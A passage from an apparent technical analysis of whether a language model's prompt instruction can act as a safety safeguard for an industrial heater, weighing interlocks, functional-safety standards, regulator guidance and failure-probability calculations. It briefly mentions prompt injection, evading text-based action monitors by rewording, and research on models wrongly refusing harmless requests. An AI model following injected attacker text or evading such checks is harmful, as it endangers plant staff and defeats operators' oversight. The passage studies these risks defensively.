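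For the tank, the supervisor could be the interlock described earlier, with a limit that the assistant cannot change. It has to get the current temperature independently of the model, because a number that the model has copied into its command could be wrong or out of date. Every command to the heater has to pass through the supervisor, which cuts the power if the temperature is missing or too old. The heater then stays off when the tank is too hot, even if the model misreads requests, loses its instructions or follows an attacker's text.

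A fixed limit can be too simple for equipment that responds slowly. Suppose the liquid must never exceed 80 °C. It warms by 2 °C a minute, the reading may be half a minute old, and heat stored in the element adds another 5 °C after the power goes off.

highest safe reading = 80 − (2 × 0.5) − 5 = 74 °C

A supervisor that waited for a reading of 80 °C before intervening could let the liquid reach 86 °C. The technical report describes this problem in systems whose state responds to commands with a delay, and suggests control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for intervening while the system can still stay within its safe region. They are usually cautious, so the plant would lose some useful heating between 74 and 80 °C.

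Cutting the power is a safe fallback for this heater, but a process that needs continued cooling would need an alternative controller that keeps the pumps running.

The supervisor can also share a point of failure with the assistant. If both use the same thermometer and it sticks at 40 °C, both will allow heating. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends safeguards that rely on different physical quantities, signal paths or power sources. In the closed tank, a pressure switch could cut the heater's power even if every thermometer were wrong, because overheating also raises the vapour pressure.

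### When the hazard does not fit a rule

Conventional supervision works for the heater because a program can test the dangerous condition with one comparison. Suppose operators instead ask the assistant to adjust recipes. Whether a new mixture is dangerous may depend on the amounts, the order of mixing and unmeasured impurities. A programmer can forbid known bad combinations, but the list will be incomplete.

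Rules can do badly outside the area they were written for. In Yang's results, the program missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a separate set that its rules did not target, which involved things like cloud accounts and databases. The rules checked the text of an action, so an attacker who knew them could word an action to avoid them. The tank's interlock is less exposed to this problem because it measures the liquid rather than checking text.

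The plant cannot write that rule, but it could write a stricter one, for example that the assistant may run only recipes a chemist has already approved. That might be a good choice for dangerous mixtures, but it removes much of the reason for having an assistant that can adjust recipes. According to the technical report, if the limits are too tight, the AI component behaves like the limiter and brings no benefit.

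A model may be most useful as a check where conventional rules are weakest, because it can detect dangers that nobody listed. But in those cases it is hard to estimate how often the model will fail, or whether a second model would fail with it. A chemist who reviews each new recipe would be a slower but more independent check.

### Three layers that all have to hold

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that agents need several separate layers of protection because the information needed for different safety checks becomes available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring water to any who need it.

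1. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's intent, permissions and policies before the robot acts.
2. The operational layer checks the current surroundings, for example whether one of the rooms is closed for a medical procedure.
3. The functional layer controls speed, force and distance while the robot moves.

Each layer relies on what the previous one guarantees. No check on the plan alone can establish that the corridor will be clear.

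To illustrate the calculation, Bensalem and colleagues give the layers success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They chose these values with published results for similar components in mind, but did not measure them on a real system. The robot is safe only if all three layers succeed, so if the layers are treated as independent, the probability that it is safe is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 0.787, which is lower than any of the three. If the layers were back-ups for one another, so that an accident required all three to fail, the probability of failure would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.04%, instead of 21%.

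Dependence therefore has the opposite effect here. With back-ups, shared failures are harmful because they defeat several safeguards at once. When every layer has to succeed, and each one's failure rate stays the same, shared failures reduce the number of runs that go wrong, because one bad run uses up several failures. The paper's results differ mainly in what they assume about this overlap:

| Calculation | Probability of safety | Assumption about dependence |
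|---|---|---|
| 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | 0.770 | None; covers the worst case |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 | Independent layers |
| 0.770 + 3 × 0.02 | 0.830 | Each pair fails together in 2% of runs |
| 0.830 − 0.004 | 0.826 | The same, and all three fail together in 0.4% of runs |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 | Each layer does better on plans that the earlier ones passed |

The first value is a valid lower bound however the layers' failures depend on each other. Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly present 0.830 as a lower bound too, though their exact value for the same case is 0.826. Adding the overlap between pairs counts each run in which all three layers fail one time too many, so the result is an upper bound. The error is small in this example, but a safety case that used the formula would overstate safety.

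The 0.857 is calculated correctly, but for a different system. If the second layer succeeds in 94% of the runs that pass the first, and in 90% of runs overall, the two layers must fail together in 4.3% of runs, not 2%. Bensalem and colleagues call the improved values illustrative and say there is not yet a good method for estimating them from an agent's records, where each step depends on earlier ones.

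None of the results would be good enough for the tank. Even 0.857 leaves a 14% probability of failure, which is outside SIL 1 if read as a PFD, though it is not strictly a PFD because it covers whole runs and several kinds of harm. The claim that three layers are "structurally required" also concerns certifying every aspect of an agent's safety, whereas functional safety deals with one hazardous event at a time. An interlock can keep the heater off without any information about what the operator intended.

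In line with the measurements, Bensalem and colleagues expect layers that share a language model to fail together. They expect some correlation even with different models, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer processes the same plan. They suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the machine's physics that shares no parameters with the language model. For the tank, that could be the calculation that gave 74 °C, running in a controller that the assistant cannot change.

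## Do standards and regulators allow a language model in a safety function?

A plant that relied on a language model to follow instructions, instead of on an interlock, would have to show an assessor which standard allows this. The edition of IEC 61508 in force since 2010 offers no practical route to compliance for a learned model. The next edition provides one for some kinds of AI, but probably not for a general-purpose language model with a safety instruction in its prompt. Government guidance on industrial control systems advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

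### One row in the 2010 edition

The software part of IEC 61508 lists development techniques in tables, with a grade for each SIL. The table on software architecture includes artificial intelligence, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and a grade of "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The heater instruction needs SIL 2, so this looks like advice against using it.

However, ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, gives the row's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Several neighbouring rows are ways of coping with a fault while a system runs, such as retrying an operation or carrying on with reduced functions. The advice therefore concerns AI that corrects faults, not AI that performs the safety function itself, such as a model that decides whether to heat a tank.

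In course notes on functional safety, Lundteigen explains "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique and says engineers should justify the technique if they use it anyway. The grade is therefore not a ban, even for fault correction.

Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. The reasons are properties that the standard elsewhere expects of safety software, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, all of which are hard to achieve with a trained model. For a language model the conclusion seems right in practice, although "does not permit" is stronger than the reasons given for it. The plant would fail to comply because it could not produce the evidence, so a new kind of evidence could in principle change the result, which would not be possible under a true ban. According to TR 5469, some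 other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, and the mature ones generally do not deal with it.

IEC 61508 is not itself a law, but a company has to follow it if a contract, a regulator or an industry rule requires it. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition of its software part lists no related directive or regulation.

### Six levels of use

The stated purpose of TR 5469 is to help developers apply AI appropriately in safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its example classification scheme has two scales. The first describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The report does not discuss prompts, so the plant examples in this table apply its definitions to cases it does not cover.

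| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The model decides whether the heater may come on, and nothing else checks |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the interlock's thermometer is failing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the interlock's program |
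| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts the software for an alarm that leaves the decision to an operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The assistant sends heater commands, and a separate interlock blocks the dangerous ones |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model answers questions about manuals on a computer with no link to the PLC |

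The heater instruction is at level A1 if the plant relies on it to prevent the fire, and at level C if an interlock prevents it. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. That closely fits the second case, because the interlock has to act less often when the model refuses more bad requests.

The level can change even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose technicians bypass the interlock for a day's maintenance, and the shift manager decides to trust the assistant to refuse requests for heat until they finish. The instruction is at level A1 for that day, though probably no one has assessed it for that role.

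The scheme allows a model to keep learning while in use only at level D. At levels A1 to C, the model must have finished learning before it went into use. Talking to an ordinary hosted model does not change its parameters, but some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations for use in later ones. Whether this counts as learning is open to interpretation. The notes cause engineers the same difficulty as continued learning, because an assistant with six months of notes may behave differently from the one they tested.

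### Three classes of technology

The second scale describes how well engineers can assess the technology:

- **Class I:** they can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that would achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods would fill the gap.

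Engineers then combine the two scales. For class I, they can apply the existing standards at every usage level. For class II, they need additional requirements at levels A1 to C. For class III at those levels, no adequate requirements were known when the report was published in 2024. At level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

A model's class depends on what engineers can demonstrate about it, not on how capable it is. A future model might refuse every dangerous request it ever received and still be in class III, if nobody could have established beforehand that it would. Better models therefore do not move into class II automatically, though new assessment methods could move even existing models there.

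One system can contain parts from several classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the software libraries that run a neural network's calculations can be class I, while deep learning models are more likely to be class II or III. The bureau's report also mentions that TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, is certified. Such a certificate is useful evidence that the software calculates correctly, but it doesn't show that the trained network's answer is safe.

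### Class II or class III?

Careful prompt writing cannot bring a language model into class I. TR 5469 distinguishes a model's general design from its parameters, the numbers that store task-specific information. If engineers set the parameters by hand, they can follow existing standards, and the model is in class I. Although an engineer writes the heater instruction by hand and anyone can read it, the instruction works only through billions of parameters learned from data. The report describes the parameters of complex models such as neural networks as often too complex to understand, analyse and verify.

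For a system to qualify for class II, engineers would choose the properties it needs, find methods to demonstrate them, and set criteria for accepting the results. They would do this for three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it, and producing outputs.

Engineers can make a reasonable case for the heater instruction at the third stage, because the rule is exact and they can run thousands of tests and check the results automatically.

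The first two stages are much harder, because the plant had no part in them and a customer of a hosted model usually cannot inspect them. Even the supplier would struggle to identify which data taught the model to respect a temperature limit, because following instructions is a general skill learned from many varied examples.

On this evidence, a general-purpose hosted model with a safety instruction belongs in class III for now. An assessor could reasonably disagree, because the definitions leave room for judgement about which methods are adequate. A small model that a manufacturer trained for one task, with documented data and a limited set of inputs, would have a stronger case for class II, but that case would depend mostly on the training and restricted inputs and very little on the prompt.

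Class III is a problem even at level C, where an interlock provides the protection. The assistant can still affect how often the interlock has to act, and no accepted method shows that it will keep that number low. Engineers can avoid the problem by assuming the worst case, so that the calculation doesn't depend on the model's obedience. For the closed tank described earlier, the target allows the heater to come on in overheated liquid at most once in 1,000 years. If the interlock has dangerous failures less often than that, and staff repair it after the first one, the target is met however often the assistant asks for heat.

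### What the third edition changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes under the name "software technology class". Under a clause in the draft of Part 1, which covers general requirements, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not mention class III.

IEC circulated the draft of the software part on 21 February 2025, a week after the first part. This draft applied to class I and to "class II and III", and referred to TS 22440 only in a note. A class III language model would therefore seem to be outside the standard according to the first part but inside it according to the software part.

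The difference looks more like incomplete editing than a decision to admit class III. The two drafts also gave different clause numbers for the class definitions. According to the foreword to the software part, the material on AI was limited to references to external guidance, so the committee had added no AI requirements of its own.

Under either wording, the plant has no known way to claim conformity for the heater instruction. The standard either excludes class III technology or sets requirements that such technology, by definition, cannot meet with known methods.

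IEC 61508 assigns no probability to systematic failures, but according to the draft of its software part, engineers may claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure if they have met all the requirements. Engineers whose plant passed 1,497 tests but met only some of the requirements could not make that claim, even if their test results were better evidence than another plant's paperwork.

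Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's catalogue still lists it as in development. The summary of changes to the first part describes the text on AI as a "clarification" of scope. AI came first in the list of technical changes in the 2025 draft of the software part, but it no longer appears in IEC's list for the final version. Neither summary shows which wording on class III was kept.

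### Three ways to misread the new edition

A supplier could correctly advertise a SIL for the computer that runs a language model, because IEC's note to the draft allows the concept of a SIL to apply to hardware that executes software of any class, including class III. That rating would cover the chance that the computer breaks, but not the chance that the model outputs a command to heat an overheated tank while the computer is working properly.

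The title of an annex on "data driven systems" could also be mistaken for guidance on machine learning. In IEC's 2025 draft, the annex's headings concern systems with few or many configurable parameters. A prompt is like a setting in that the customer adds it to a finished product, and a supplier might argue that it should be treated as one. But no supplier has shown what a language model does with every prompt a customer might write, whereas the manufacturer of a certified temperature switch has shown what it does at any permitted setting before an engineer sets the limit to 80 °C.

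The third possible misunderstanding concerns mild hazards, because the draft excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less integrity than SIL 1. Suppose that overfilling a water tank wets the floor, and the owners want this to happen five times less often. A prompt that stopped four out of five overfills would be enough, and IEC 61508 would not apply. The exclusion means only that the risk is too small for this standard to regulate the safeguard, not that the prompt is certified.

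### The companion document is unfinished

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. It will be a technical specification, a type of document that committees use when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. According to Genorma, the first part of TS 22440 became a registered project in May 2024.

According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, that part will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and for AI that engineers use as a development tool. Engineers will have to use it alongside the ordinary functional safety standards. The British institute, BSI, says the specification applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and that it considers how security threats can affect safety. Such threats matter more for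 language models than for most technology, because a hostile sentence in a document can change what a model does.

A specification that covers all types of AI could still contain requirements that no language model can yet meet.

The third part of TS 22440 will give examples of application. The comment and voting period on its committee draft closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the draft still needs further approval before publication. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before the requirements part of TS 22440 is ready, the standard will refer manufacturers of class II systems to requirements that are still in draft. They could follow the draft, but an assessor would have to decide how much weight to give that.

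### Advice for industrial control systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as the tank's PLC. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They define safety as functional safety, so their conclusion is about accidents with equipment, not offensive or inappropriate text.

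Their reason is that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false information. A model that decides whether the tank is too hot to heat is making this kind of decision.

That sentence applies less clearly if an interlock makes the decision and the assistant only proposes commands, but other parts of the guidance still apply. The agencies want owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved. They also encourage designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no lasting access into that network. An assistant that writes directly to the PLC goes against both recommendations. Owners should also keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

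CISA and its partners accept some AI near dangerous equipment. Their examples include PLCs that run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting anomalies or maintaining a known safe state. They expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, where a mistake is further from the machinery. Their definitions are broad enough to count conventional PLC programs as AI without machine learning, which would include the tank's interlock. A warning about "AI" in general would therefore have been too broad to be useful, and the agencies name language models specifically.

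In a worked example of what they consider a suitable use, an imaginary company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The identified risk is that the company might replace equipment too early, which would waste money. Staff would have weeks to question the prediction, whereas the operators might have minutes to respond to a wrong heater command.

The guidance is not legally binding. It treats prompts mainly as a weakness, and its list of risks includes prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads. For unreliable models, it directs owners to governance, testing, monitoring and failsafe mechanisms, but not to written instructions for the model. The agencies also recommend contracts that let operators switch off AI features and require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice. Either term would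 help a plant that depends on a hosted model, although a supplier can report only the problems it has noticed.

### Machinery law and road vehicles

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding law and applies from January 2027. It allows machine learning in safety functions, but if a safety component's behaviour evolves by itself, fully or partially, through machine learning, the manufacturer cannot declare on its own that the component conforms. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, has to assess it.

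A mixing tank with a powered stirrer would normally count as machinery, but whether a language model counts as self-evolving is debatable. A manufacturer could argue that the provision does not cover the model because its parameters stay fixed between updates. An assessor might reply that the model acquired its behaviour through machine learning and that the supplier keeps changing it. If the provision did not apply, the manufacturer would avoid the compulsory outside assessment but would still have a general duty to build safe and reliable control systems.

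The regulation also says that control systems that evolve or work with some autonomy must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must allow safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep the records for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. None of these rules mentions instructions to a model. A manufacturer could write the machine's permitted task into a system prompt, but the legal requirement concerns what the machine does, so software that blocks any action outside that task would be much easier to defend.

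Car makers have gone further in adapting functional safety to AI, because automated driving depends on learned perception. ISO (2024) published a voluntary specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, with a section on applying ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, to developing AI systems. TR 5469 also refers to ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a function's performance. For example, a camera system can fail to recognise a pedestrian even if it has no broken part or programming error.

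That idea suits the heater instruction better than the usual notion of a fault, because a model that misreads "get this batch back on schedule" may be running exactly as its developers built it. But a driving system's maker normally chooses the sensors, collects the training data and defines the conditions in which the car may drive itself, while a plant that writes one sentence for somebody else's general-purpose model has done no equivalent work.

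Standards for sensors that detect people near machines can also accommodate AI. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, existing documents on these sensors break the task into measurable parts, such as requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply that requirement whether or not the software uses AI. They could set a similar requirement for the tank's temperature reading, but they have no comparable tolerance for how far an operator's wording can vary before the model misunderstands it.

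### A legal argument from cybersecurity

Lawyers have begun to ask whether a company can breach its duties simply by relying on a language model. Ludvigsen (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* that many uses of language models conflict with both EU cybersecurity law and accepted security practice. The paper is mainly about developers who use these models to design and deploy security systems. Security deals with attackers, while functional safety deals mostly with accidents, but Ludvigsen treats preventing physical harm as a main reason for security.

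Ludvigsen contrasts language models with symbolic AI, which follows rules that people have programmed. He regards symbolic systems as fully predictable because they answer only within those rules, and concludes that replacing language models with them would remove most of the weaknesses. The tank's interlock is a very simple program of this kind. Ludvigsen adds that both kinds of AI have trouble meeting basic duties of traceability, the ability to establish later how a system reached its result. CISA and its partners similarly warn that a company may need a robust audit trail of an AI's decisions to comply with regulations, and may find it difficult to produce one.

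Ludvigsen cites studies of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023 as showing that language models are unfit to write anything but the simplest code, but models have improved too much since then for those studies to support the claim. The points about predictability and traceability depend less on capability. If a model heats a tank that is already hot, a log can show the request, the temperature and the command, but not why the model disregarded the instruction.

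Ludvigsen proposes remedies short of a general ban, including secondary systems around the model, security practice beyond the legal minimum, and leaving language models out of some situations. The traceability problem is smaller when a model only helps to build a safeguard. If the model drafts the interlock's ten lines of code, an engineer can check each line against the requirement before the program controls the heater.

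## What credit could a prompt be given in a safety design?

The heater instruction has no known route to a SIL, but safety analysts also give credit to safeguards without one. They can credit trained operators and ordinary control systems with reducing risk by a factor of up to ten each, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1.

A factor of ten would matter to the quiet plant, which has 0.5 dangerous requests a year and a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01. If the plant relies on an interlock and gives the prompt no credit, the interlock needs a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. If the prompt counts for a factor of ten, the interlock needs much less:

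PFD ≤ 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.02

That is only SIL 1, so the plant could probably buy a cheaper interlock.

### Credit for people who follow procedures

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular reviews of all three, 0.01 may be achievable. But HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* confirms that claiming a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten makes the whole function, operator included, a safety instrumented system. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) never uses a failure probability below 0.1 in a LOPA.

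Even 0.1 has conditions. Bridges and colleagues accept it on expert judgment alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can act without other people, and can see whether the action worked. Otherwise the site has to test the response or calculate its PFD:

PFD = 0.0008 × practice factor × multipliers for working conditions

The practice factor is about 27 for an operator who practises the response once a year, so the PFD is 0.022 under good conditions. Slight fatigue doubles it to 0.044, and a procedure that is at most 75% accurate multiplies that by another 20, to 0.88. Bridges and colleagues consider both conditions normal in the industry. A PFD above 0.1 earns no credit, so many operators with a written procedure would not qualify. Bridges and colleagues criticise companies that claim 0.1 just because they have a procedure and a training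 programme.

They prefer drills. At three companies, staff handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 drills, which covered 12 tasks. If the drills were independent, that supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below about 0.03 for the tasks taken together. But no single task had more than 12 drills, and because the operators were handed a card, the drills didn't test whether they would notice the alarm.

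The heater instruction compares well with this. It has an explicit limit, and the model can answer within seconds and without help. The surrounding software could provide the feedback by reporting whether the heater is on. At ten seconds a test, the plant could run 120 tests in 20 minutes, more than the three companies ran in total.

A target of 0.1 also allows for some failures on kinds of request that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of dangerous requests are of such kinds, and the model fails on all of them. To keep the total failure rate below 0.1, the engineers need 56 independent tests of the familiar kinds, with no failures. No number of tests of those kinds would meet the earlier target of 0.002.

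### "The same can be said about humans"

Engineers argued about this comparison on the System Safety mailing list in February 2025. Les Chambers (2025) wrote in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* that no prescribed measures existed for evaluating a language model's safety integrity, and that its behaviour was a mystery even to its creators. Derek Jones (2025) replied to each point that "the same can be said about humans."

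Jones has a point. Nobody can inspect an operator's brain, and using HSE's figures does not require it. An assessor who rejects a prompt only because the model is opaque would have to reject operators too. A case against the prompt must rest on some other difference between people and models.

One candidate is the data on human error. Engineers have studied it for decades and know many of the conditions that make it worse, such as fatigue or a misleading display. The three companies that ran the drills believe that testing a sample of operators and tasks is enough, because similarly qualified people responded in the same way. Engineers can test models far more cheaply, but results for one model may not hold for its successor. Engineers also know less about which conditions affect a model's errors. In McMillan's tests of coding agents, described earlier, the task made a large difference, but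 the length of the instruction file made no detectable difference.

People also notice dangers that a procedure leaves out. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* says that people tend to compensate for the remaining errors in a procedure that is 95% accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, a newsletter article, argues that language models are weaker in novel conditions because they lack direct experience of a plant. That is a reason to keep people in the control room, but it is not why they get credit. Bridges and colleagues give credit only for the response that the operator has practised, and exclude any response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault.

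The most important difference between a model and a human operator is that copies of a model fail in the same way. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about a simple sum in 60 ways, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" For 49 of the 60 versions, it answered no either every time or not at all. If one operator misunderstands a phrase, a colleague on the next shift may still understand it, but a model that misunderstands it will probably do so on every shift and in every plant that uses the same assistant.

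Even the rules for crediting people would exclude the model in some cases. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator for correcting their own mistake, because whatever caused the mistake may still be present. By the same rule, the heater instruction gets no credit when the model itself decides to heat the tank. HSE's own laboratory said in a presentation on LOPA that HSE would also not accept credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or who has other demands on their time (HSL, 2016). An assistant that reads the temperature from the control system while handling other requests resembles that operator.

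An assessor might also refuse to judge software by rules meant for people. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) told Chambers on the same mailing list that standards govern safety-critical code in most industries Ladkin knows.

### The factor of ten for ordinary control systems

Some software gets credit without being built to a SIL. A plant's basic process control system keeps it running normally. Under clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, engineers may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection layer in this system. Ed Marszal, who has contributed to the US committee on the standard since 1994, discussed the clause in a 2025 podcast by the consultancy Kenexis.

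Marszal's example is an industrial furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A safety system can put out the flame, but restarting the furnace takes a long time, so many plants have the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. If a failed pump caused the loss of flow, this function can be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of ten. If the flow controller caused it, the function probably gets no credit, because it usually relies on the same flow sensor as the controller.

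The heater instruction is in a similar position, because it might qualify only when the mistake comes from outside the model.

Clause 9.3.4 also limits how much can depend on the ordinary control system. For any one accident sequence, engineers may claim at most two protection layers within that system, or one if the system caused the problem. Clause 9.3.5 requires those layers to be independent enough to achieve the risk reduction claimed for them. Marszal's rule of thumb is that they should have separate sensors, input cards and output cards, and share only the central processor. Two layers designed this way can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

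This works because a processor rarely fails compared with everything else in the two layers. But two safeguards that share a language model share the part most likely to fail. According to a note to the clause, a backup controller on standby is also not independent of the main one, since they share firmware and undetected failures. A second copy of the same language model is not independent of the first for the same reason.

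A factor of ten or less still comes with duties. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* sets out what inspectors should expect of such functions. It was not written for language models, but the plant could use it as a checklist:

| What HSE expects | The heater instruction |
|---|---|
| Competent staff | The plant needs people who understand the model as well as the process |
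| A clear, precise and unambiguous specification | Met, if it also covers a missing temperature reading |
| Independence of control and safety functions, where reasonably practicable | Not met, because one model does both |
| Accurate documentation of parts and settings | Possible for the prompt and software, but limited for a hosted model |
| Periodic inspection and maintenance | Staff can check which prompt and model version are in use |
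| Periodic testing for hidden faults | Easy, and much faster than for a valve |
| Control of changes and of access to software | Possible only if the supplier cannot change the model unannounced |

Independence is the hardest of these to meet. An interlock is practicable for the heater, so the plant could hardly argue that it had to use the same model for both control and safety.

### Fewer demands on the interlock

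A prompt can also help even if the analysis doesn't count it as a safeguard. If it makes the model refuse more bad requests, fewer dangerous commands reach the interlock. How much safer this makes the tank depends on how often those commands still arrive.

Suppose the busy plant, with its 200 dangerous requests a year, fits an interlock that develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 100 years on average. Staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find. The heater comes on in a hot tank only if a dangerous command arrives while a fault is hidden. If the commands arrive at random:

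heater failures per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]

Here λ is the rate of hidden faults, D is the number of dangerous commands that reach the interlock each year, and T is the time between tests in years. The formula counts each fault once, because staff would repair the interlock after the first failure.

| Dangerous requests the prompt stops | Commands reaching the interlock per year | Heater failures per year |
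|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.0100 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.0095 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.0057 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 0.0009 |

The plant's target is at most 0.001 heater failures a year. A prompt that stops nine out of ten dangerous requests reduces failures by only about 5%, because if the interlock has a hidden fault, one of the remaining 20 commands will usually cause a failure long before the next test can detect the fault. With this interlock, the prompt would have to stop about 99.9% of dangerous requests to meet the target.

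The same prompt helps much more in the quiet plant. It reduces dangerous commands from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, and heater failures fall by 88% because staff now usually find a hidden fault before the next dangerous command.

That creates a temptation to count the benefit twice. Suppose one analyst uses 0.05 dangerous commands a year because the prompt stops the rest, and a colleague then lists the prompt as a protection layer with a PFD of 0.1. The calculation for the interlock becomes:

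PFD ≤ 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.2

An interlock that fails on one demand in five now looks good enough, but the tank would actually burst 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. Engineers in a busy plant could easily make this mistake if they take the number of dangerous commands from the interlock's log. The prompt has already reduced that number, so claiming credit for the prompt as well would count its effect twice.

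According to another Kenexis episode, clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 limits the rate an analyst can use in the first step. Engineers cannot assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. A system claimed to have a lower rate has to meet the requirements for a safety system. If the assistant counts as part of the ordinary control system, the analyst has to use a rate of at least 0.088 a year instead of 0.05.

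It is safer to choose an interlock that would meet the target without the prompt. If an update makes the model ignore the instruction, the interlock's log shows the commands rising from 20 to 200 a year, and plant staff learn of the problem while the tank is still protected.

### How far system prompts reduce unwanted behaviour

*Chunky Post-Training* gives some evidence that prompts can make unwanted behaviour much rarer. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for requests that make a model behave inappropriately, such as by refusing a harmless request or contradicting a true statement. They reworded the 45 most effective requests from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most experiments, the models misbehaved in tens of percent of answers.

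Repeating the search and tests on Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them gave much lower failure rates, but the prompts "do not solve these issues". The search targets weak points, so neither set of rates measures how often the models fail in ordinary use. None of the behaviours involved a physical hazard, and newer models have replaced those tested.

It is also unclear why the prompts helped. The cause may have been their detailed descriptions of good behaviour, or simply the extra text. In a separate experiment, Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model that had learned to reject true statements about who invented what. It rejected them less often when examples came before the question, even when those examples showed the model rejecting false claims in the same format. If the heater instruction helped partly because it added text, its benefit could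 change when someone edited an unrelated part of the prompt. The plant would have to measure the benefit with the complete prompt and keep measuring it.

### Advice to operators about hydrogen leaks

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (October 2026) propose using AI to reduce demands on an emergency shutdown system without relying on the AI for safety. Their design, described in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, would warn operators about leaks while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. The gas can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that point, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically, which is safe but costly and disruptive.

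The AI consists of seven small neural networks and a statistical model, rather than a language model. The networks estimate the size of a leak from its first ten seconds, and the statistical model then forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast approaches 4%, the system recommends measures such as slower fuelling or more ventilation, but it cannot carry them out itself. An operator decides whether to take them.

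In tests on data from a 5.8-metre channel, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points. That error is large relative to a 4% limit, and a shutdown system based on these forecasts could act far too late. The forecasts can still be useful as advice, because the shutdown relies on measured concentrations and works even when a forecast is wrong.

Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI to usage level D, for AI that cannot affect the safety function. Level C seems more accurate, because the design is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as an example of level C. The AI also gets its readings from the shutdown system's own sensors. This does no harm while the AI is given no credit. But if the owners later claimed a tenfold risk reduction for operators responding to its warnings, a faulty sensor could defeat both the warning and the shutdown.

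### Mistral's safe_prompt setting

Mistral, a French AI developer, once offered a safety prompt as a setting called safe_prompt. When a customer switched it on, Mistral's software put a short text that began "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" before the conversation. According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt*, its models then declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts. Mistral does not say how many questions were in the set, and even 29 refusals without a failure would support only a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for questions of that kind.

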